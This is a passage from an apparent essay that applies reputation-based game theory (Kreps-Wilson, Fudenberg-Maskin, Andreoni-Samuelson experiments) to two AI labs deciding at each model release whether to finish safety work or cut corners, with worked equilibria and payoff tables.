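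In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar position with a different model. Their two firms know each other's payoffs, and each chooses how fast to develop at every moment. In one equilibrium, firms with equally advanced technology both pause while that technology is not too far above a safety threshold. They race in another equilibrium, which exists even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

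### A lab that retaliates

In a long enough game with a reciprocator, cooperation doesn't depend on the two sides happening to expect it. The same is true with the unforgiving type in Rasmusen's example, which defects permanently after the first defection.

The 1982 argument also works for the unforgiving lab, and is shorter. If the rival cuts corners first, a lab that was careful afterward would reveal itself as an opportunist, so both types of lab cut corners from then on. The rival therefore gets at most *a* in total from its lapse and all later releases. By being careful until the lab cuts corners, the rival would get at least *pn* + *b*, as in Step 3. The rival is therefore certain to be careful while *n* is above (*a* - *b*)/*p*. With the running payoffs and a prior of 20%, this holds while more than 10 releases remain.

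The opportunist lab can then count on a careful rival until that point. If the rival will still be careful at the next release, the lab does better to wait, since being careful now and cutting corners next time brings 2.5, against 1.5 for cutting corners now. So in every sequential equilibrium, both sides are careful while more than 11 releases remain, which means the first 89 in a game of 100. For tit-for-tat, the proof guaranteed only 14 careful releases, or the first 72 with the extra assumption in Step 8. Some of the difference comes from the looseness of the tit-for-tat bounds, but some of it is real, because a rival that cuts corners even once against an unforgiving lab loses that lab's cooperation for good. The drawback is that a single misunderstanding would have the same effect.

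Both of these labs discipline their rival only because they are willing to release a model without the full safety work. If either lab's board adopted an unbreakable rule against doing so, and the rival believed it, that lab would become the principled company, whose rivals have no retaliation to fear. For most of a long game, the threat alone is enough. But when a rival cuts corners once against a reciprocator and then goes back to being careful, the public gets two rushed models at successive releases instead of one. The payoffs in the table leave out most of the harm to the public.

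Simulations also suggest that choosing safety conditionally works better than always choosing it. To interpret their AI race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Under their reference settings, players who always chose Unsafe did best when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%. At 60%, players who began with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent did best. At 90%, players who began with Safe and then responded did best. Players who always chose Safe did not do best at any of the three levels.

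### Punishing without cutting corners

The lab could stay careful and punish its rival in some other way, such as releasing a finished model sooner, competing for the rival's customers, or ending research sharing. The table doesn't include such moves, but they are easy to add.

Suppose the rival cut corners at the previous release and is careful at this one. Suppose also that the lab can take 1 from the rival by giving up 0.25 itself. The last column adds the 1.5 that the rival got by cutting corners. The rival would have had 2 if it had been careful both times.

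| Lab's reply | Lab's payoff now | Rival's payoff now | Rival's total over both releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners | 1.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| Careful, with a penalty | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Careful, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The penalty is large enough to deter the rival, as any penalty above 0.5 would be if the rival were sure to face it. But cutting corners in reply is the lab's most profitable choice at that release, and Step 2 of the proof relies on this. Staying careful and imposing the penalty leaves the lab 0.75 worse off than cutting corners would. An opportunist would accept that loss only to protect its reputation, and at the final release it wouldn't accept it at all. Step 2 therefore doesn't apply to safe punishment, and without it the 1982 guarantee no longer follows. A lab committed to safe punishment might still sustain cooperation in a long game, but that needs its own proof.

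A real penalty also has to be something the lab normally refrains from doing. If taking the rival's customers is profitable, the lab is presumably already trying to do it, so threatening it adds nothing. Selling below cost would be a real threat, but an expensive one. Releasing a model sooner compromises safety unless the lab has finished its safety work and was waiting for some reason other than outside testing. Withdrawing shared research hurts the rival commercially if the research makes models more capable, but if it makes them safer, withdrawing it makes the rival's next model more dangerous for everyone, including the lab.

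Penalties that hurt the punisher can also fail because the punisher has too little reason to carry them out. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) illustrates this with a game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. A player who breaks the agreement gains 1. To punish it, the other player has to accept -2 in every round of the punishment, while the offender gets 0. The punisher will do this only if refusing would bring a still longer punishment, and that threat needs another to back it up. If future payoffs count for less than present ones, these threats eventually fail because the later punishments are too distant to matter enough. Fudenberg and Maskin note that finite games have the same limitation. A small lab that starts a price war with a much richer one would be in the punisher's position.

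The remedy for two players is for both to punish each other at the same time for a fixed number of rounds, restarting the count if either stops early. Each takes the action that holds the other to the lowest payoff. In the release game that action is cutting corners, so the remedy requires the behavior that safe punishment was meant to avoid.

Wider research on punishment gives some support to the idea of a separate penalty, though mostly for groups of more than two players. *When Punishment Pays* argues that pairs don't need one, since tit-for-tat already sustains cooperation between two players. In larger groups, a player who retaliates by defecting hurts everyone, including those who cooperated, so a separate penalty is useful because it can single out the offender. That argument applies to some extent even with two labs, because a rushed model also endangers people who don't work for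 either. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* treats retaliation as a separate act and suggests that it may benefit the punisher by deterring others, if they can find out about recent punishments. A lab's rival would see a price cut, but it might not be able to tell a punishment from ordinary competition.

### Choosing the type chooses the outcome

These cases show that the outcome depends heavily on which unusual type the rival has in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin prove how much it can vary with that type. An older result, the folk theorem, concerns games that never end. Under this theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In the release game that payoff is 0, because a lab can guarantee itself at least 0 by cutting corners, and its rival can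 hold it to 0 by doing the same. The theorem therefore covers every pair of average payoffs that are both above 0 and that some mixture of the table's four cells can produce.

Fudenberg and Maskin extend this to long games with a known end. For any such pair of payoffs and any small probability, a long enough game has a version in which each player has that probability of being an unusual type, and otherwise has the ordinary payoffs. Some sequential equilibrium of that version gives the players nearly the chosen payoffs on average. The theorist must be free to choose what the unusual type does.

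Suppose the lab is always careful and the rival cuts corners at six releases out of every ten. The lab then averages 0.1 and the rival 1.3. This arrangement can be supported if each side's unusual type keeps to its part as long as everyone has done so, and cuts corners for good after any departure. Early in a long game, ordinary labs will imitate these types. A lab that departs gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. With a 20% chance that the rival is the unusual type, the always-careful lab can expect at least about 0.2 × 0.1 × *n* - 0.4 from the remaining *n* releases if it keeps to the arrangement. That is more than it would get by departing once *n* is above roughly 100. For steady mutual care, where the average payoff is 1, about 10 releases are enough. The same method supports an arrangement in which both labs are careful only once in twenty releases.

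Fudenberg and Maskin's result is weaker than the 1982 theorem by Kreps and colleagues in one respect. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suitable equilibrium exists, choosing what the players do and believe after someone departs from it, whereas the 1982 theorem shows that every equilibrium is cooperative once the unusual type is a reciprocator.

One objection is that if a suitable type can support almost anything, the reputation approach predicts nothing until somebody says which type the players have in mind. That would undercut part of the approach's appeal, which was that it seemed to leave far fewer equilibria than the theory of endless games. Weinstein and Yildiz agree that predictions in such models are highly sensitive to the set of types. Fudenberg and Maskin accept the formal point, but reply that one can argue for or against an equilibrium based on how believable the type behind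 it is.

That reply is partly convincing. Tit-for-tat is a simple rule, and Kreps and colleagues point out that it won the prisoner's dilemma tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It is hard to imagine a company secretly devoted to letting its rival rush six releases in ten. But we can't use plausibility to choose between a reciprocator and a principled lab, because both are believable descriptions of an AI company that cares about safety, and they have opposite effects in the release game. A lab that never stops racing is also plausible.

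A rival may also consider several types at once, and then the possibility of a principled lab has a harmful effect. Suppose the rival thinks the lab may be principled and otherwise expects it to respond as a reciprocator would. At the start of a 100-release game, the rival can test the lab by cutting corners once and then being careful. If the lab retaliates, the rival loses 1 compared with steady care. If the lab stays careful, the rival has found a principled lab and can cut corners at the remaining 98 releases, for a total gain of 49.5. The test is worth making if the chance of a principled lab is above about 2%. If the lab would otherwise never forgive, the test puts nearly all later cooperation at risk, and the chance would have to be above about two thirds.

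## How cooperation ends and how many releases it needs

If the rival considers only one unusual type, a reciprocator, and gives it a 20% chance, the 1982 proof shows that both labs can be expected to be careful until 28 releases remain. The proof doesn't cover the last 28 releases, so it doesn't apply to any part of a ten-release game. To find out how such a game goes, we have to work out the play near the end, which Kreps and colleagues left unsolved. With the running payoffs (*a* = 1.5, *b* = -0.5), we can do this by working backward from the final release.

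The setting is again Model 1, in which only the lab's type is in doubt.

### The last two releases

At release 10 the rival and an opportunist lab both cut corners, however good the lab's reputation is. A reciprocator lab is careful there if the rival was careful at release 9.

An opportunist lab therefore gains nothing by being careful at release 9, so it cuts corners there too. Suppose the rival was careful at release 8. If it is careful again at release 9, it gets 1 from a reciprocator and *b* from an opportunist. At release 10 it then cuts corners and gets *a* from a reciprocator, which is still careful. If it cuts corners at release 9 instead, it gets *a* from a reciprocator immediately but nothing at release 10, when the reciprocator retaliates.

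The rival exploits a reciprocator exactly once in either case. Being careful at release 9 only puts one more release in front of that, which is worth *p* + (1 - *p*)*b* on average. The rival is therefore willing to be careful if

*p* + (1 - *p*)*b* ≥ 0, or *p* ≥ -*b*/(1 - *b*).

With the running payoffs, this is one third.

### A chance of 40%

At release 8, with three releases left, an opportunist lab waits to cut corners if the rival will be careful at release 9. Waiting earns it 1 now and *a* at release 9, while cutting corners immediately earns it *a* and then nothing. Given that, the rival has four plans worth comparing.

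| Rival's choices at releases 8, 9 and 10 | Expected payoff | With *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful, cuts corners | 1 + *p* + (1 - *p*)*b* + *pa* | 1.7 |
| Careful, cuts corners, cuts corners | 1 + *pa* | 1.6 |
| Cuts corners, careful, cuts corners | *a* + *b* + *pa* | 1.6 |
| Cuts corners throughout | *a* | 1.5 |

The plan in the top row beats the one below it under the condition we already have. Given that condition, it is also at least as good as cutting corners throughout if *a* is at most 1/(1 - *p*), and at least as good as the remaining plan if *a* + *b* is at most 1. These conditions are sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. Adding releases at the start doesn't make them stricter, because the rival earns another 1 for being careful in each one, and cutting corners once and then immediately being careful again earns *a* + *b* over two releases instead of 2.

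In the running example, *a* + *b* is exactly 1, and the other conditions each require *p* ≥ 1/3. So a 40% chance is enough, and a ten-release game goes as follows.

| Release | Opportunist lab | Reciprocator lab | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 9 | Cuts corners | Careful | Careful |
| 10 | Cuts corners | Careful | Cuts corners |

If the lab is an opportunist, it exploits the rival at release 9 and finishes with 9.5 to the rival's 7.5. If the lab is a reciprocator, the rival exploits it at release 10 and finishes with 10.5 to the lab's 8.5. The rival doesn't know which type it faces, so its expected total from trusting the lab at release 9 is 8.7. Cutting corners at that release would give it an expected 8.6, so trust gains it only 0.1.

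With these numbers there is no other equilibrium. While three or more releases remain, an opportunist lab does better by being careful even if it expects the rival to cut corners at that release, because a rival facing a reputation of 40% will want to make up for the lapse immediately afterwards. Since the lab is then sure to be careful, the rival's best response is the one shown in the table. The extra assumption in Step 8 of the proof is therefore not needed here.

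The condition on *a* + *b* affects who breaks off cooperation. Suppose that *a* is 1.8 instead of 1.5, with *p* still at 0.4. From release 8 on, being careful twice and then cutting corners earns the rival 1.82. Cutting corners at release 8, being careful at release 9 to make up for it, and cutting corners again at release 10 earns it 2.02. The rival therefore cuts corners first, whichever type of lab it faces. An opportunist lab can foresee this but still does best to be careful at release 8, because it loses 0.5 there and gains 1.8 at release 9, when it retaliates while the rival is careful again.

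### A chance of 20%

When *p* is below one third, the rival will be careful at release 9 only if the lab's reputation has risen by then. Reputation can rise only at a release where an opportunist might have cut corners. For the rival to still be careful near the end, opportunist labs must therefore sometimes betray it earlier.

Suppose that three releases are left and the lab's reputation is 20%. In equilibrium, an opportunist lab is then careful with probability 1/2. If it were certain to be careful, its reputation would stay at 20%, the rival would cut corners at the next release, and the lab would have given up 0.5 for nothing. If it were certain to cut corners, the rival would take any careful lab to be a reciprocator and trust it at the next release, so an opportunist would do better by being careful. The lab must therefore randomise, and a careful choice must raise its reputation to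 exactly one third, where the rival is indifferent. Only a probability of 1/2 does this, because 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The rival then faces a lab that will be careful with probability 60%. If the rival is careful too, it expects 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 at this release. If the lab turns out to be careful, the last two releases are worth another 0.5 to the rival, so its expected total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the rival cuts corners, it expects 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 now and nothing more later, so it cuts corners. In a game of only three releases with *p* = 0.2, the labs are never careful at the same time. The rival cuts corners at the first release, the lab retaliates or exploits it at the second, and the rival cuts corners at the third.

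With four releases left, however, the rival is careful. The opportunist lab randomises in the same way, but the rival has more to gain from the later releases. A lab that has just reached a reputation of one third is certain to be careful at the following release. If an opportunist sometimes cut corners there, being careful would raise its reputation above one third and the rival would be sure to trust it next time, so it would never want to cut corners. The three remaining releases are then worth 1.5 to the rival instead of 0.5. Being careful with four releases left is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3 to the rival, while cutting corners is still worth 0.9.

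With five or more releases left, an opportunist lab gets 1.5 by cutting corners immediately. If it is careful instead, it gets 1 now and can still get 1.5 at the next release, so it waits, and its rival has no reason to cut corners first. In a ten-release game, both labs are careful at the first six releases. The example below shows one way the last four can go for an opportunist lab.

| Release | Opportunist lab | Rival |
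|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Careful | Careful |
| 7 | Careful with probability 1/2 | Careful |
| 8 | Careful | Careful with probability 1/3 |
| 9 | Cuts corners | Careful with probability 1/3 |
| 10 | Cuts corners | Cuts corners |

The rows for releases 8 and 9 assume that the lab was careful at release 7. If it wasn't, both labs cut corners from release 8 on.

The rival probably cuts corners at release 8, even though the lab has just passed its test and improved its reputation. If the rival were sure to be careful at release 8, no opportunist would cut corners at release 7, so passing would not improve the lab's reputation. An opportunist that passes gets 1 at release 7, then averages 0 at release 8 and 0.5 at release 9. The total is 1.5, the same as it would get by betraying the rival at release 7. The rival could spread its care over releases 8 and 9 a little differently, but releases 1 to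 6 are the same in every sequential equilibrium.

### Smaller chances

The same method works for smaller values of *p*. With four releases left and a reputation *q* below 1/3, the lab is careful with a total probability of 3*q*, the only probability that raises its reputation to 1/3 after a careful release. Being careful is then worth 9*q* - 0.5 to the rival, and cutting corners is worth 4.5*q*, so the rival is careful if *q* is at least 1/9. The threshold is therefore 1/9 with four releases left, compared with 1/3 with two left. An opportunist lab whose reputation is below 1/9 has to raise it to 1/9 before it can raise it to 1/3.

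Repeating the calculation gives a required reputation of 1/27 with six releases left, 1/81 with eight and 1/243 with ten, so it falls by a factor of three for every two additional releases left. For a given *p*, the end phase lasts 2*k* releases, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which 1/3^*k* is below *p*. Both labs are certain to be careful while more than 2*k* releases remain. With *p* = 0.05, *k* is 3, because 1/27 is about 3.7%, and the end phase is six releases long. With *p* = 0.01, it is ten releases long.

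The result is this simple because *a* + *b* = 1, which makes the temptation to cut corners the same size whether or not the rival is careful. Whenever *a* + *b* = 1, the required reputation falls to -*b*/(1 - *b*) of its previous value every two releases. If the temptation is only 0.1 per release (*a* = 1.1, *b* = -0.1), that fraction is 1/11, and a 5% chance leaves an end phase of four releases. If the temptation is 1 per release (*a* = 2, *b* = -1), the fraction is 1/2, and the same 5% chance leaves an end phase of ten.

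### How long a pretence lasts

We can also put an upper bound on how often an opportunist lab gets close to the end without betraying anyone. This bound holds whenever *a* + *b* ≤ 1, not only when the sum is exactly 1.

At the last release where the rival might still be careful, an opportunist lab cuts corners, because the rival will cut corners at every later release and the lab has no reason to protect its reputation. If the rival was careful at the previous release, it faces the decision we worked out for release 9, and will be careful only if the lab's reputation is at least -*b*/(1 - *b*). If the rival cut corners at the previous release, the lab is now retaliating, so a careful rival gets *b* for certain. Its only reason to accept that is to exploit a reciprocator at the next release, which is worthwhile only if the reputation is at least -*b*/*a*. When *a* + *b* is at most 1, this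 second threshold is at least as high as the first, so in both cases the reputation must have reached -*b*/(1 - *b*) for the rival to be careful.

Let *s* be the probability that an opportunist lab has followed tit-for-tat without a break up to this point. A reciprocator has certainly done so, and Bayes' rule gives a lab with a clean record a reputation of

*p* / (*p* + (1 - *p*)*s*).

Setting this to at least -*b*/(1 - *b*) and rearranging gives

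*s* ≤ *p* / ((1 - *p*)|*b*|),

where |*b*| is the size of the loss from being the only careful lab. For *p* = 0.05 and the running payoffs, the limit is 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.5), or about 10.5%. For *p* = 0.01 it is about 2%.

The exact solution matches this. With *p* = 0.2, the formula gives 50%, which is the chance that an opportunist passes the test at release 7. With *p* = 0.05, an opportunist must pass two tests to reach a reputation of one third. In the first, with six releases left, it is careful with probability 8/19, and being careful raises its reputation from 5% to 11%. In the second, it is careful with probability 1/4, and being careful raises its reputation to 33%. The chance of passing both is 2/19, or 10.5%.

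A clean record therefore raises a lab's reputation much more late in the game than early on. In a game of 100 releases with *p* = 0.05, a lab's reputation is still 5% after the first 94 careful releases, but passing both tests then raises it to more than 30%.

At the first release of the end phase, with six releases left and *p* = 0.05, the rival expects the lab to cut corners with a probability of 55%. The rival is careful anyway, because being careful is worth 0.85 to it over the rest of the game and cutting corners is worth about 0.68.

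### What the bound guarantees

The exact solution shows that cooperation can survive with far fewer remaining releases than the general bound suggests. The table compares the two for the running payoffs. When more releases remain than the bound in the last column, Step 6 of the proof shows that an opportunist lab is certain to play tit-for-tat.

| Chance of a reciprocator | Length of end phase | Releases out of ten at which both are certain to be careful | General bound |
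|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 8 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 6 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 | 4 | 102 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 502 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 0 | 5,002 |

The bound on the total number of releases in which a lab cuts corners holds without the extra assumption in Step 8, but it is higher still. It is 46 releases if the chance that one lab is committed to safety is 40%, 326 if the chance is 5%, and 1,606 if it is 1%.

The last column gives the theorem's bound, not the number of releases that cooperation needs. A bound of 102 means only that the proof, with all its rounding, can't rule out cut corners when fewer than 102 releases are left. If *p* is 5% and the game has ten releases, the theorem guarantees nothing, but both labs are careful at the first four releases. Lowering *p* from 5% to 1% multiplies the bound by about five but adds only four releases to the end phase.

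With these payoffs, the chance that one lab is committed to safety must be above 1/9, or about 11%, to keep both labs careful through most of a ten-release game. Whether 11% counts as small is a matter of judgment. If the chance is above 1/81, or about 1.2%, both labs are certain to be careful at least at the first release. If it is below 1/243, the rival cuts corners from the start.

How long the game would last in years depends on how often the labs release. At four joint releases a year, an end phase of six releases would last 18 months, while reaching the bound of 102 releases would take more than 25 years and reaching the bound of 502 about 125 years. At one joint release a month, these times would be six months, eight and a half years and 42 years. No company plans for a final release a century away, so for a chance of 1% the bound is of little practical use at either pace. The exact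 figure of ten releases would take two and a half years at the slower pace and ten months at the faster one, which is within the range of ordinary business planning.

More frequent releases also shorten the end phase in calendar time. Kreps and Wilson show this for the chain-store game by dividing a fixed period into more and more rounds, each with proportionally smaller stakes. The newcomers' decision depends on how many occasions the store has left to demonstrate its toughness, so as the rounds become shorter, they stay out until almost the last instant. This also applies to the release game, because shrinking all the payoffs in the same proportion doesn't change anybody's choice. If two labs replaced one big release a year with four small ones, an end phase of six releases would last a year and a half instead of six years.

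### The chain store's simpler ending

The chain-store game is the standard example of a game whose whole ending economists can write as a formula. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a newcomer gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gains *c*, an amount between 0 and 1, when the store gives way and loses 1 - *c* when the store fights. It therefore stays out when the probability of a fight is above *c*.

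An ordinary store doesn't fight the last newcomer, because there are no later ones to deter. Only a tough store would fight, so the last newcomer stays out if the store's reputation for toughness is above *c*. If the reputation is some lower figure *q* when the second-to-last newcomer decides, an ordinary store randomises so that a fight would raise its reputation to exactly *c*. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a fight must then be *q*/*c*. The newcomer stays out if *q*/*c* is above *c*, which means *q* is above *c*². The threshold is *c*³ with three newcomers left, and *c* to the power *n* with *n* left.

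Each extra newcomer multiplies the required reputation by *c*, so the end phase lasts about log *p* / log *c* newcomers. If *c* = 1/2 and the chance that the store is tough is *p* = 1/1,000, newcomers stay out as long as ten or more remain, since (1/2)¹⁰ is just under 1/1,000.

In Milgrom and Roberts's version, nobody has to randomise. Each newcomer has its own alternative to entering, and the store has its own cost of fighting, which only it knows. A store with a fairly low cost will fight at a point where a store with a higher cost would give way. To the newcomers, this looks the same as a store that tosses a coin. This is also a more natural way to read the probabilities in the release game. The rival may be unsure how strongly an opportunist lab with six releases left is tempted to stop its safety work, even if the lab doesn't choose at random. In that case, 8/19 would be roughly the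 share of possible opportunists that still do better by waiting.

Milgrom and Roberts also find that when the chance of a store with a fixed habit becomes very small, the probability that fighting deters later newcomers stays well above zero. The probability that a fight takes place goes to zero, because almost nobody tests the threat. In the release game the lab is always tested, because both labs have to release a model every time.

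The chain-store game and the prisoner's dilemma also differ in the last round. *Kreps and Wilson Chainstore Paradox Article, JET 1982; The Intuitive Criterion* (Rasmusen, 2004) notes that a chain store might never be seen to give way, even in that round. If the store has fought every newcomer in several earlier entries, its reputation may be strong enough to keep the last newcomer out. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary player always defects in the last round, regardless of reputation.

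### Why the formula doesn't carry over

The release game can't in general be treated as a chain-store game with different numbers, although the end phase in the running example also grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. The rival lab is there for the whole game, whereas a chain store meets each newcomer only once, but this doesn't explain the difference. Kreps and Wilson considered a store that faces a single newcomer repeatedly, and found that the equilibrium is the same as long as only the store's type is in doubt. They also tried a version in which the store and the newcomer choose at the same moment, as the labs do, and the result was almost identical except near the end.

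The difference comes from how the committed type behaves. A tough store always fights, whatever happened before. A newcomer's choice today can reveal something about the store, but it can't change what a tough store will do tomorrow, so all a newcomer needs to know about the past is the store's reputation. A reciprocator, however, will be careful tomorrow if the rival is careful today. The rival's willingness to be careful can therefore depend on its own last choice as well as on the lab's reputation.

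With two releases left, a rival that was careful last time will be careful again if the lab's reputation is at least -*b*/(1 - *b*), while one that cut corners needs it to be at least -*b*/*a*. These thresholds are equal when *a* + *b* is 1, which is why the running example needed only one series of thresholds. If *a* were 1.3 instead of 1.5, they would be 33% and 38%, so a reputation of 35% would be enough for a rival that had just been careful but too low for one that had just cut corners. Calculating every earlier threshold would then require accounting for both possibilities, and for the chance that an opportunist lab might aim for either reputation. There is no reason to expect the result to be a simple power of one number.

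Even in the chain-store game, the formula holds only if the store gains more from deterring one newcomer than it loses in one fight. Kreps and Wilson report that if it gains less, newcomers still stay out early in a long game, but near the end they have to consider the last several rounds as well as the store's reputation.

The ending is even harder to calculate if each lab is unsure about the other. Kreps and Wilson analyze a chain-store game of this kind, in which a single newcomer may be so determined that it would enter even if the store were certain to fight. Unless one side's reputation is much stronger at the start, the two play a game of chicken. The store keeps fighting and the newcomer keeps entering, each with a small chance of giving in at every round, and both reputations rise until one of them does. Kreps and Wilson call the exact solution extraordinarily tedious to write out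 and solve a continuous-time version instead.

In this case it does matter that both players stay for the whole game. When Kreps and Wilson had each newcomer, determined or ordinary, play only once, an ordinary newcomer nearly always stayed out immediately, since it had little to gain by pretending to be determined. The long fight occurs only if both sides have a reputation worth protecting, as two AI labs would. But the labs' interests are less opposed than those of a store and a newcomer, because both labs benefit when one takes the other for a reciprocator.

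Shared interests don't guarantee cooperation either. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps and Thomas (1997) for an endless game in which two players each get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Each has some chance of being committed to that action. If that chance is small and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which each gets almost nothing. A player who tries to lead by example may have to do so for too long to make it worthwhile, because the other has just as much reason to wait.

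A related problem arises when the other player also stays for the whole game. By repeating an action, a player can convince the other that it will keep doing so if nothing changes. That doesn't show how it would react if the other responded differently, and a wary opponent might suspect a trap. Wolitzky notes that a reputation becomes effective again if one possible type punishes the other player for failing to respond as it should. Tit-for-tat does this, which fits with his remark that in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, a small chance of a reciprocator on each side still supports cooperation until the last few rounds. He gives no formula for the number of those final rounds, and describes games with two long-lived reputation-builders as "subtle and not well-understood".

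## A final release that matters more than the rest

The last model in a series would probably be the most capable, so more revenue and more danger could depend on it than on any earlier one. We can model this by multiplying all four payoffs at the final release by a number *S* and leaving the other releases unchanged. With *S* = 10 and the running payoffs (*a* = 1.5, *b* = -0.5), mutual care at release 10 is worth 10 to each lab. A lab that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 15, and the careful one gets -5.

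### Raising the stakes of the last release

The rival and an opportunist lab still cut corners at release 10, because each gains 0.5*S* by doing so, whatever the other does. The larger stakes change the rival's decision at release 9.

Suppose the rival was careful at release 8. As with equal stakes, an opportunist lab cuts corners at release 9, while a reciprocator is careful there and stays careful at release 10 only if the rival is careful now. If the rival is careful at release 9, it expects

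*p* + (1 - *p*)*b* + *pSa*

over the two releases. If it cuts corners, it expects *pa*. Being careful is at least as good if

*p* ≥ -*b*/(1 - *b* + (*S* - 1)*a*).

With *S* = 1 this is the one third found earlier for equal stakes. With the running payoffs it simplifies to 1/(3*S*).

| *S* | Chance of a reciprocator needed at release 9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
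| 100 | 0.33% |

The rival can still exploit a reciprocator only once. When *S* is 10, doing so is worth 1.5 at release 9 and 15 at release 10, so the rival has a strong reason to wait, which requires being careful at release 9. With a 5% chance of a reciprocator, a careful rival loses 0.425 on average at release 9 but gains an expected 0.75 at release 10. A rival that cuts corners at release 9 gains an expected 0.075 only.

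Cooperation therefore lasts longer, although there is a complication at release 8. With a 5% chance and *S* = 10, a ten-release game goes as follows.

| Release | Opportunist lab | Reciprocator lab | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 8 | Careful | Careful | Cuts corners |
| 9 | Cuts corners | Cuts corners | Careful |
| 10 | Cuts corners | Careful | Cuts corners |

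The rival cuts corners at release 8 because it has just enough time to make up for it. It gains 0.5 there, then loses 0.5 at release 9 by being careful while the lab retaliates. But an opportunist would probably have exploited it at release 9 anyway, so the extra loss is only 0.075. As in the earlier example with *a* = 1.8, an opportunist lab foresees the lapse but still does better by being careful at release 8. The rival doesn't start any earlier, because cutting corners at release 7 instead would leave it 1 worse off.

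Both labs are careful at the first seven releases, up from the first four when the stakes are equal. If the chance that a lab is committed to safety is 1%, they are certain to be careful at the first four releases instead of none. More generally, with the running payoffs, multiplying the final stakes by *S* divides by *S* the reputations required with two, four, six or more releases left. The early lapse makes the end phase three releases long when the chance is between 1/(3*S*) and one third.

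The improvement looks smaller if we weight each release by its stakes. With *S* = 10, the ten releases have a total weight of 19, and the seven careful ones make up 37% of it, compared with 40% for the four careful releases when stakes are equal. The rival waits to betray the lab until the release where betrayal does the most harm, so the public gets more safe models before the final release but not a safer final model.

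A final release that matters less than the others has the opposite effect. If *S* is below one third, the required chance of a reciprocator is above 100%, so even a rival certain that it faces one cuts corners at release 9, because the last release is worth too little to wait for.

### An experiment with movable stakes

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested what people do when the stakes shift between two plays of a prisoner's dilemma. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 undergraduates each played 20 two-play games, with a new partner every time, for a total of 1,100 games. In each play, a student could either pull *x* points to themselves or push 3*x* points to their partner. If both pushed, each got 3*x*, and if both pulled, each got *x*. A student who pulled while the partner pushed got 4*x*, and the partner got nothing. Subtracting *x* from each payoff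 and dividing by 2*x* gives the payoffs in the running example.

The values of *x* in the two plays always added up to 10, and the computer chose the split at random. The table gives the results for some of the splits. Joint earnings are the two partners' combined points over both plays, which could range from 20, if nobody ever pushed, to 60.

| Share of stakes in second play | *S* | Cooperated in first play | Cooperated in second play | Joint earnings |
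|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

The split that produced the most cooperation depends on how we count it. Players cooperated most in the first play when the second play had 90% of the total stakes. When choices in both plays are counted equally, cooperation was highest with 80% in the second. Joint earnings, which weight each cooperative choice by what it was worth, were highest with 60%. Andreoni and Samuelson fitted a curve to all the games, which put the best share at 65%, nearly twice the stakes of the first play. Even with the best split they tried, pairs achieved less than a third of the possible gain from cooperating.

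Andreoni and Samuelson had predicted a peak of this kind from a model with many types of player. Some always want to cooperate, some never do, and the rest want to cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. As the second play becomes more important, more players cooperate in the first to encourage their partner. But these extra cooperators are the ones most likely to defect in the second play, which now carries more of the stakes. Beyond some point, the effect of their defections outweighs that of the extra cooperation in the first play.

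Of the 894 games with something at stake in both plays, 232 began with mutual cooperation. Both players cooperated again in only 26 of those, and both defected in 127. Mutual cooperation followed by mutual defection was rare when the stakes in the second play were small and common when they were large.

These results support the reasoning about release 9, because people were much more willing to cooperate when more depended on what their partner would do next. They also support the prediction that the betrayal comes when the most is at stake. They fit the two types of the 1982 model less well. Andreoni and Samuelson point out that in a two-play version of that model, ordinary players should either all cooperate or all defect in the first play, depending on whether the second play's share is large enough relative to the prior. With these payoffs and a prior of 20%, they should all switch from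 defecting to cooperating when the share reaches 62.5%. Instead, the students' cooperation rose gradually. Differences in the students' guesses about their partners, or a wider range of types, could explain this.

The students cooperated less in the second play when there was more to lose, with cooperation falling from 38% to 8%. Andreoni and Samuelson acknowledge that their own model doesn't explain this, and in the release game a reciprocator follows its rule whatever the stakes. If companies are like the students, the chance that a lab would really behave like a reciprocator at the final release might shrink as *S* grows. A final release that matters more would still help the labs reach it safely, as long as that chance shrank by a smaller factor than *S* rose. That seems to have happened in the experiment, where *S* rose ninefold between an even split and a 90% share while second-play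 cooperation fell from 14% to 8%.

We can learn little from the experiment about whether the labs would do better overall if the final release mattered more. The students' total stakes were fixed, so raising the stakes of the second play meant lowering those of the first, whereas raising *S* adds to the last release without taking anything from the others. The students also played for only a few dollars, and only twice, so they had no long run of earlier plays to protect.

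In a follow-up, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players divide the stakes between the two plays themselves. Each partner proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Joint earnings were again highest with 60% of the stakes in the second play, and players moved towards that split with experience. They also earned more from it than players who had it imposed by the computer. Two labs can't choose how much their last model will matter, but they may be able to choose how much they risk on each other first, for example by trying a small joint delay before agreeing to a long one.

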